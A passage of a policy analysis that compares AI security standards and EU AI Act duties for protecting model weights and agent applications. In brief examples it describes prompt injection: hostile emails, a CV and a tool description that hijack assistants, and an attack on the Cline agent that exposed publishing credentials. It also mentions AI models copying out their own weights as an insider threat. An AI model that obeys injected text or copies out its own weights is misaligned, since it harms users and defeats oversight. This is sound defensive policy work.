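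How quickly requirements change also doesn't match the division between weights and applications. RAND expects the measures against hostile prompts in its security levels for weights to change quickly. On the application side, the rule that an agent should have only the permissions it needs is decades old and will probably outlast every model now on sale. Separate standards for weights and applications would therefore each have some parts that change quickly and others that hardly change. Separating requirements by how often they need revision would be more useful.

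Splitting a standard doesn't guarantee speed. NIST gave agents their own volume of overlays, and that volume is last in the planned order.

### The case for changing slowly

Builders need the rules for shielding a room to stay the same until the room is finished. Auditors need time to learn a requirement, and buyers can't easily compare two suppliers that met different versions of a standard. Developers would have to start building soon to meet the SL5 Standard by 2028 or 2029, but Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine the draft significantly and say that new evidence may change its requirements. Developers therefore risk building the wrong thing if they start now and missing those dates if they wait for a final version.

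Frequent revision also makes references to a list unreliable. Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list for language models, but unbounded consumption is sixth on the 2026 list. A contract that required protection against "the sixth entry" without naming an edition would have changed from a rule about permissions to one about runaway costs.

ATLAS has had similar problems. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, a page in its separate catalog of defences, gives that technique the number AML.T0104. The July 2026 ATLAS data file has no such number but lists nearly the same text as AML.T0115.002, so the original number lasted about six months. The file also contains at least two wrong cross-references. One meant for stolen session cookies points to an entry on attackers who deploy their own agents, and another, in a recommendation on logging, points to an entry on writing instructions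 for models. These mistakes are easy to correct and matter little to an analyst looking for ideas, but they would matter much more if a supplier could lose its certificate over an entry.

Another worry is that security companies may get catalogs to list the threats they sell protection against. In September 2025, ATLAS gained 15 techniques and sub-techniques, and MITRE credits the security company Zenity with helping to develop new ones for agents. Zenity publicized the additions as part of its own work on securing agents. Its chief technology officer also sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. Still, security companies often see new attacks first, so leaving them out would make the catalogs worse.

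There is no good evidence that this has distorted either catalog. The companies that took part in MITRE's project included banks and a hospital operator, which have more reason to want a short and accurate list. Slowly revised standards are also subject to commercial influence. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Standard, which their employers might one day have to meet.

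### How to link a stable standard to a changing list

The simplest way to keep a standard up to date is to have it cite an outside list. PCI DSS version 1.2, from 2008, named common web application flaws from an OWASP guide and required companies to use the current guide if OWASP updated it. That kept the requirement up to date without a new version of PCI DSS, but it also let OWASP's volunteers change what companies had to do. Version 2.0 referred more generally to industry best practices and gave the OWASP guide as one example.

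Citing a dated version avoids this problem, and MITRE makes that easy for ATT&CK, its older catalog. According to its *Version History*, MITRE releases a major version about every six months, records the dates on which each version was current, and keeps the old ones at permanent addresses. An auditor could therefore look up what version 18.1 contained even after version 19.0 replaced it in April 2026.

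A standard for agents could use ATLAS in the same way:

1. Every six months, the standard's owner chooses a version of ATLAS and checks it for renumbered, duplicate or doubtful entries.
2. Suppliers have 90 days to test their products against any new techniques that apply to them.
3. Each certificate names the version that the supplier used.

It would take up to six months for a new entry to be included in the next chosen version, then another 90 days. The link would therefore add three to nine months to the 12 to 16 months MITRE took to describe tool poisoning and poisoned descriptions.

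The owner could also use ATLAS's labels for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown it can work, "demonstrated" means that it worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means that a real attacker has used it. A standard could require tests only for techniques that are at least "demonstrated". In the July 2026 file, that would include poisoned descriptions but not hostile text in a tool's replies, which MITRE still labels "feasible". This would keep out speculative threats, but tests for those that turn out to be real would come later.

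Future start dates suit requirements that take time to carry out. When the PCI Security Standards Council published PCI DSS 4.0 in March 2022, it made most of the new requirements optional until March 31, 2025, so shops had three years to budget for them. The same approach would work for requirements on secure buildings and chips, but three years is far too long to wait for protections against attacks on agents. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to their tools, came out only in November 2024.

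Separately updated annexes probably have the best record. FIPS 140-2, the 2001 predecessor of the current US standard for cryptographic modules, listed approved encryption methods in annexes, which NIST revised repeatedly while the main standard stayed the same. A weight standard could similarly keep its access limits in the main text and put its tests for hostile inputs in an annex. ETSI plans something slightly similar. CADE reports that a separate Technical Report will apply the principles of EN 304 223 to generative AI.

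All of these methods need an owner who decides when a change takes effect. The PCI council and NIST can decide this for their own standards, but nobody currently could for a document that combined RAND's levels with OWASP's lists.

### What lag data would settle the question

Researchers could build a timeline like the one for tool poisoning for each of perhaps 30 threats. They should choose the threats from incident reports and research papers, because a sample drawn from the catalogs would leave out every threat the catalogs missed. For each threat, they would record the first public report, the first known attack, the first entry in each catalog, the first formal requirement, and the date by which most companies complied.

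Researchers would most need to count the successful attacks between a threat's first catalog entry and the formal requirement, then check whether an older, more general requirement would have stopped them. For example, if the email customer had let its assistant write only to approved recipients, and the mail system had enforced this, neither a poisoned description nor a hidden blind copy would have sent private mail to a stranger. If general requirements would have stopped most of these attacks, slow standards would do little harm as long as companies followed them. Agents would need rules that can be changed within months if most of the attacks got past every general safeguard.

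The same data could show how often the fast catalogs raise false alarms. ATLAS records when each technique was added and labels how strong the current evidence for it is. If MITRE also kept a dated record of changes to those labels, researchers could measure what share of the techniques labeled "feasible" were used by real attackers within two years. A low share would be a good reason for a standard to wait for stronger evidence before adding requirements.

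## How European law combines the two kinds of duty

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both the theft of models and attacks on applications, but in different articles that bind different companies. The two duties share the Act's definitions but hardly any requirements. The Act is the closest thing to a real test of the arguments about merging the two standards.

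### Articles 15 and 55

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which are mostly systems for uses that the Act singles out, such as screening job applicants. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* says these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures against:

- poisoned training data
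- poisoned pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a hostile email that makes an assistant misbehave fits the third item on any natural reading.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do harm across the EU. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* shows that a recital (an explanatory passage) calls for this protection to last for the model's whole life cycle.

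The two articles differ in much the same way as OWASP's lists and RAND's levels. Article 15 lists attacks, while Article 55 names what to protect. Neither specifies how strong an attacker the company must stop, and words like "appropriate" and "adequate" leave a regulator with little to measure. Nolte and colleagues studied both articles in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and found shortcomings that they hoped later standards would address.

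### The Code's security goal

For Article 55, most of the detail is in a voluntary document. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, devote one of the ten commitments in their Safety and Security chapter to security. Under this commitment, Commitment 6, and the reporting rules in Commitment 7, a developer that signs the Code has to:

1. Set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop.
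2. Put measures in place to meet the goal, including those in the Code's Appendix 4.
3. Explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how the measures meet the goal. The explanation also has to say how far they align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example.

The developer chooses which attackers its security goal covers, but they must include at least insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code's glossary describes in nearly the same terms RAND uses for OC3.

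| | RAND's SL3 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | The same, with a budget of up to €1 million |
| Insiders | An employee with sensitive access | Staff, spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights |
| States | Left to SL4 and SL5 | Only if the developer expects them |
| People with access to the weights | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | A limit, but no number |
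| Outside testing | An elite team with access to design and code | Reviews and red-teaming "as appropriate" |
| Level of detail | 262 controls in RAND's 2026 version | 25 objectives, each with at least one measure |

The Code therefore requires developers to defend against at least the attackers in SL3, but it doesn't require SL3's measures. A developer could follow Appendix 4 and still fall well short of RAND's list. But following the appendix may not be enough, because the Code also requires measures that meet the goal.

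This is stricter than ISO 27001, under which a developer could formally accept the risk of theft by a crime syndicate. A developer that signed the Code would have to include protection against such syndicates in its security goal, although the Code doesn't specify how confident the developer must be of stopping them.

The Code's weak point is its treatment of state attackers. It tells developers to consider their models' current and expected capabilities, and a company with one of the world's best models could hardly claim that no intelligence agency is interested in it. But the Code doesn't specify a budget or team size for a state attacker, so two developers could both name states in their security goals and prepare for very different operations.

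Appendix 4 mixes ordinary IT security with measures specific to weights. The ordinary measures include multi-factor authentication, filters for phishing emails and regular software updates. The developer must also keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and transit, and harden the software through which people use them, for example by limiting the rate of output. Other measures include background checks, isolated environments for models that might try to copy themselves, and checks of training data for tampering. The training data checks protect a model's integrity, which RAND left out.

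A developer may replace a listed measure if the replacement achieves the same objective. For example, the Code calls for encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip. A developer could instead keep its keys in a separate hardware vault and justify the change to the AI Office. This is stricter than the flexibility ISO allows, because the objective stays fixed and a regulator reads the justification. How well it works depends largely on whether the AI Office has enough security specialists to judge these justifications.

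The Code also exempts a model from Commitment 6 entirely if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The exemption is sensible in principle, but capabilities don't form a single scale. Kimi K3, for example, beats some closed models only at certain tasks, so it isn't clear which of those models would be exempt. As downloadable models improve, more developers will be able to argue that the commitment no longer covers their older models.

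### Jailbreaks, misuse and incident reports

The Code treats jailbreaks as a matter of safety, not security. Under Commitment 5, a developer's safeguards must withstand attempts to jailbreak the model or retrain it to remove its limits. Commitment 6 covers theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release. A developer therefore has one duty to keep criminals from stealing the model and another to keep them from misusing it through a valid account.

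These safeguards are meant to reduce systemic risks. Developers must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and critical infrastructure.

Samwald and colleagues never mention prompt injection by name. A developer might have to address it if one hostile message could hijack agents at thousands of companies, since that would do harm on a large scale. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older and weaker models are generally easier to hijack. A developer could therefore fairly argue that ordinary prompt injection isn't a systemic risk.

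Incident reporting is where the Code comes closest to treating both subjects together. Developers that sign it must send a first report within a deadline that depends on what their model's involvement led to:

| Result | Days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 |
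| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

They then have to update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Act's own definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers malfunctions and other incidents that lead to the kinds of harm in the other three rows. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches or stolen weights. Without the Code's addition, a developer could argue that a theft of weights didn't count until somebody used the stolen model to cause harm.

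### The draft standard for high-risk systems

The detail for Article 15 should come from a formal standard, prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Their draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It warns that the text may change and should not yet be called a European Standard.

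Under the draft, the provider of a high-risk system has to describe the system and its surroundings, identify weaknesses and threats, decide which risks matter, choose and test measures, and document everything. The draft is organized around the attacks in Article 15, with separate parts on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack, which would include giving an email assistant narrow permissions.

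Unlike Article 15, the draft names prompt injection and defines both the direct and indirect kinds. But its clause on threats to generative AI is at most a page long, while the one on poisoned data is about two pages. Length is a crude measure, and other clauses may also apply to injection, but the draft follows a list of attacks that lawmakers settled before agents were widely used.

The draft deliberately leaves out conventional IT security and refers readers to other standards for it. It covers attacks that reconstruct a model by querying it, as one kind of confidentiality attack, but not the theft of weights from a badly protected server. The Code does cover conventional IT security, and its appendix begins with passwords and software updates.

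CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately addresses a weakness. They also say that nobody can eliminate all the risks and that the standard does not guarantee protection against every attack. This is more honest than the SL5 Standard's requirement that screening systems "must resist" attacks that bypass them, but it makes objective criteria harder to write. Nobody can yet justify a particular pass mark for prompt injection, so the criteria will probably have to concern whether the provider ran suitable tests and acted on the results.

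Providers would also be free to replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if they justified it in the system's technical documentation. A small company may need that freedom, but a careless provider could use it to justify a weak filter. For many high-risk systems, no outside body would check the justification before the product went on sale.

### When a standard counts as proof

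A harmonized standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request. If a company complies with a harmonized standard, EU law presumes that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then have to prove otherwise.

The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. A company that follows the draft standard prEN 18282 may be well prepared, but it gets no legal benefit yet.

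A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide the presumption either, because ISO didn't write that standard at the Commission's request for the AI Act. The standard also covers how an organization manages AI, while Article 15 concerns whether a particular system resists attacks. The draft of prEN 18282 gets the relationship between management systems and technical measures about right, since it recommends an AI management system in an annex but doesn't treat it as a substitute for technical measures.

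Several other routes can help a company show that it complies:

| Route | Which duty | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonized standard | Articles 15 and 55 | Presumption, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| EU cybersecurity certificate | Article 15 | Presumption for the cybersecurity requirement |
| Common specifications written by the Commission | Articles 15 and 55 | A substitute where suitable standards are missing |
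| Code of Practice | Article 55 | A way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists |
| Another adequate method | Article 55 | The Commission assesses it case by case |

The second row is based on The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, the third on the European Commission's *Article 41*, and the last two on *Article 55*. The Code is weaker than a harmonized standard, and by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

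Article 40 applies to both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and it does not prevent European standards bodies from writing one harmonized standard for both duties. The separation comes from the duties themselves and from how the Commission and the standards bodies have divided the work.

### Who answers for the hijacked assistant

Suppose the developer's model has systemic risk, and the email customer in the EU builds its assistant on that model. Someone sends a hostile email, and the assistant forwards private correspondence.

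Article 55 requires the developer to protect its weights, but nobody stole them. The developer also has to stop people from using the model for things like weapons development, but that didn't happen here. So far it has probably not broken any duty.

The customer is both a deployer and a provider of the assistant it built. Under the Act, anyone who uses an AI system professionally is a deployer, and a company is a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. The customer probably isn't a provider of the underlying model, even if it has fine-tuned the model on its old emails, because the European Commission's FAQ says that companies that modify a model become model providers only in exceptional cases.

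Article 15 doesn't apply to an ordinary email assistant, because it isn't high-risk. Being its provider therefore makes little difference, and neither company has a duty under the AI Act's security provisions to make the assistant resist prompt injection.

Suppose the customer also uses the assistant to rank job applicants. That is a high-risk use, so the customer would have to meet Article 15 once it applies. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV, much like the candidate in David C's example, and it changes the ranking. Article 15 describes almost exactly this kind of attack, in which an outsider alters a system's output by exploiting a weakness.

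| Duty | Ordinary email assistant | Assistant that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Developer | Developer |
| Withstand jailbreaks that create systemic risks | Developer | Developer |
| Make the assistant resist injection | Nobody, under the AI Act | Customer |
| Test the model and the assistant's permissions together | Nobody, under the AI Act | Customer |
| Report a serious incident | Developer, if its model was involved | Developer and customer |
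| Protect personal data | Customer, under data protection law | Customer, under data protection law |

The developer's duty to report may not work well. The leak could count as a serious incident if it breached data protection law, but the developer would see only a request to forward some email. Under the Code, developers should tell customers how to report incidents to them, but this helps only if the customer notices the leak and wants to report it.

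Data protection law fills part of the gap. The customer has to keep personal data reasonably secure whatever software it uses, and a regulator could decide that letting an assistant write to strangers was careless. The law wouldn't help much if the email contained trade secrets and little personal data. It also doesn't specify in advance which permissions the customer should remove.

The gap matters more for coding agents. Writing software doesn't by itself make an agent like Cline high-risk under the AI Act, yet the attack on Cline gave an outsider the credentials to publish a popular extension. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software products, may cover some of these cases. But the AI Act classifies applications mainly by their use, and the damage an agent can do depends at least as much on what it can access.

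The Act also leaves a gap for weights, because it doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, although the Code calls on developers to manage risks throughout that period. The European Commission considers that some internal uses bring a model within the rules, such as use in processes essential for providing a service to others. But a developer that kept its best model purely for its own research might argue that neither the market rules nor these exceptions applied. That model would be the one most worth stealing, and the SL5 Standard is mainly meant for models of this kind.

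### Different starting dates

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed them with amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into products have until August 2, 2028, Leaseurope (2026) reports. The assistant that ranks job applicants is a stand-alone high-risk system.

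The change came partly because the standards weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that this delay, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The duties on powerful models went ahead, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement role.

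Developers that signed the Code have already promised the AI Office much of what it would need to check their security. They must give the office their full safety and security framework within five business days of confirming the framework. They must also submit a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report includes any available results from outside security reviews. The public gets only summaries, which can leave out details that would help an attacker. This is a reasonable solution to the secrecy problem that outside auditors face.

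For at least 16 months, the Commission can act against a frontier developer that protects its model weights poorly, but no one can enforce Article 15 against a company whose recruitment tool follows instructions hidden in CVs.

### Which position the law supports

The AI Act gives little support to a merged grade. It covers both model weights and AI applications, but it gives no company a combined score, and lawmakers evidently saw no need for one. The security goal in the Code suggests that RAND's attacker classes can work in regulation for weights, but nobody has tried to use them for Article 15.

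The European example supports separate duties more strongly than it supports a single standard. The developer has to protect the model, and whoever builds a high-risk system has to protect that system, so each is responsible for something it controls. The different starting dates also show a practical benefit. If one standard had covered both, the delay in writing the part on high-risk systems could have postponed the rules on weights as well. However, some of the difference in speed arose because the Code didn't need formal approval from national standards bodies, and it might have been finished just as quickly if it had covered applications too.

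The Act contains parts of a shared base, such as common definitions and a legal route for standards to count as proof of compliance, but no common list of safeguards. Under the Code, developers should check training data for tampering, and prEN 18282 has a clause on poisoned data, but neither document refers to the other. A company that trains a powerful model and also sells a recruitment tool would have to work out for itself whether one set of checks satisfies both.

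Neither of the two carefully written duties applies to the unprotected email assistant, which is the kind of gap that critics of separate standards fear. Lawmakers could close it without merging the standards, by requiring whoever sets an agent's permissions to limit and test them if the agent reads text from strangers and can send data or money out of the company. This duty would cover both Cline and the email assistant, and a shop with a simple chatbot could meet it in an afternoon.
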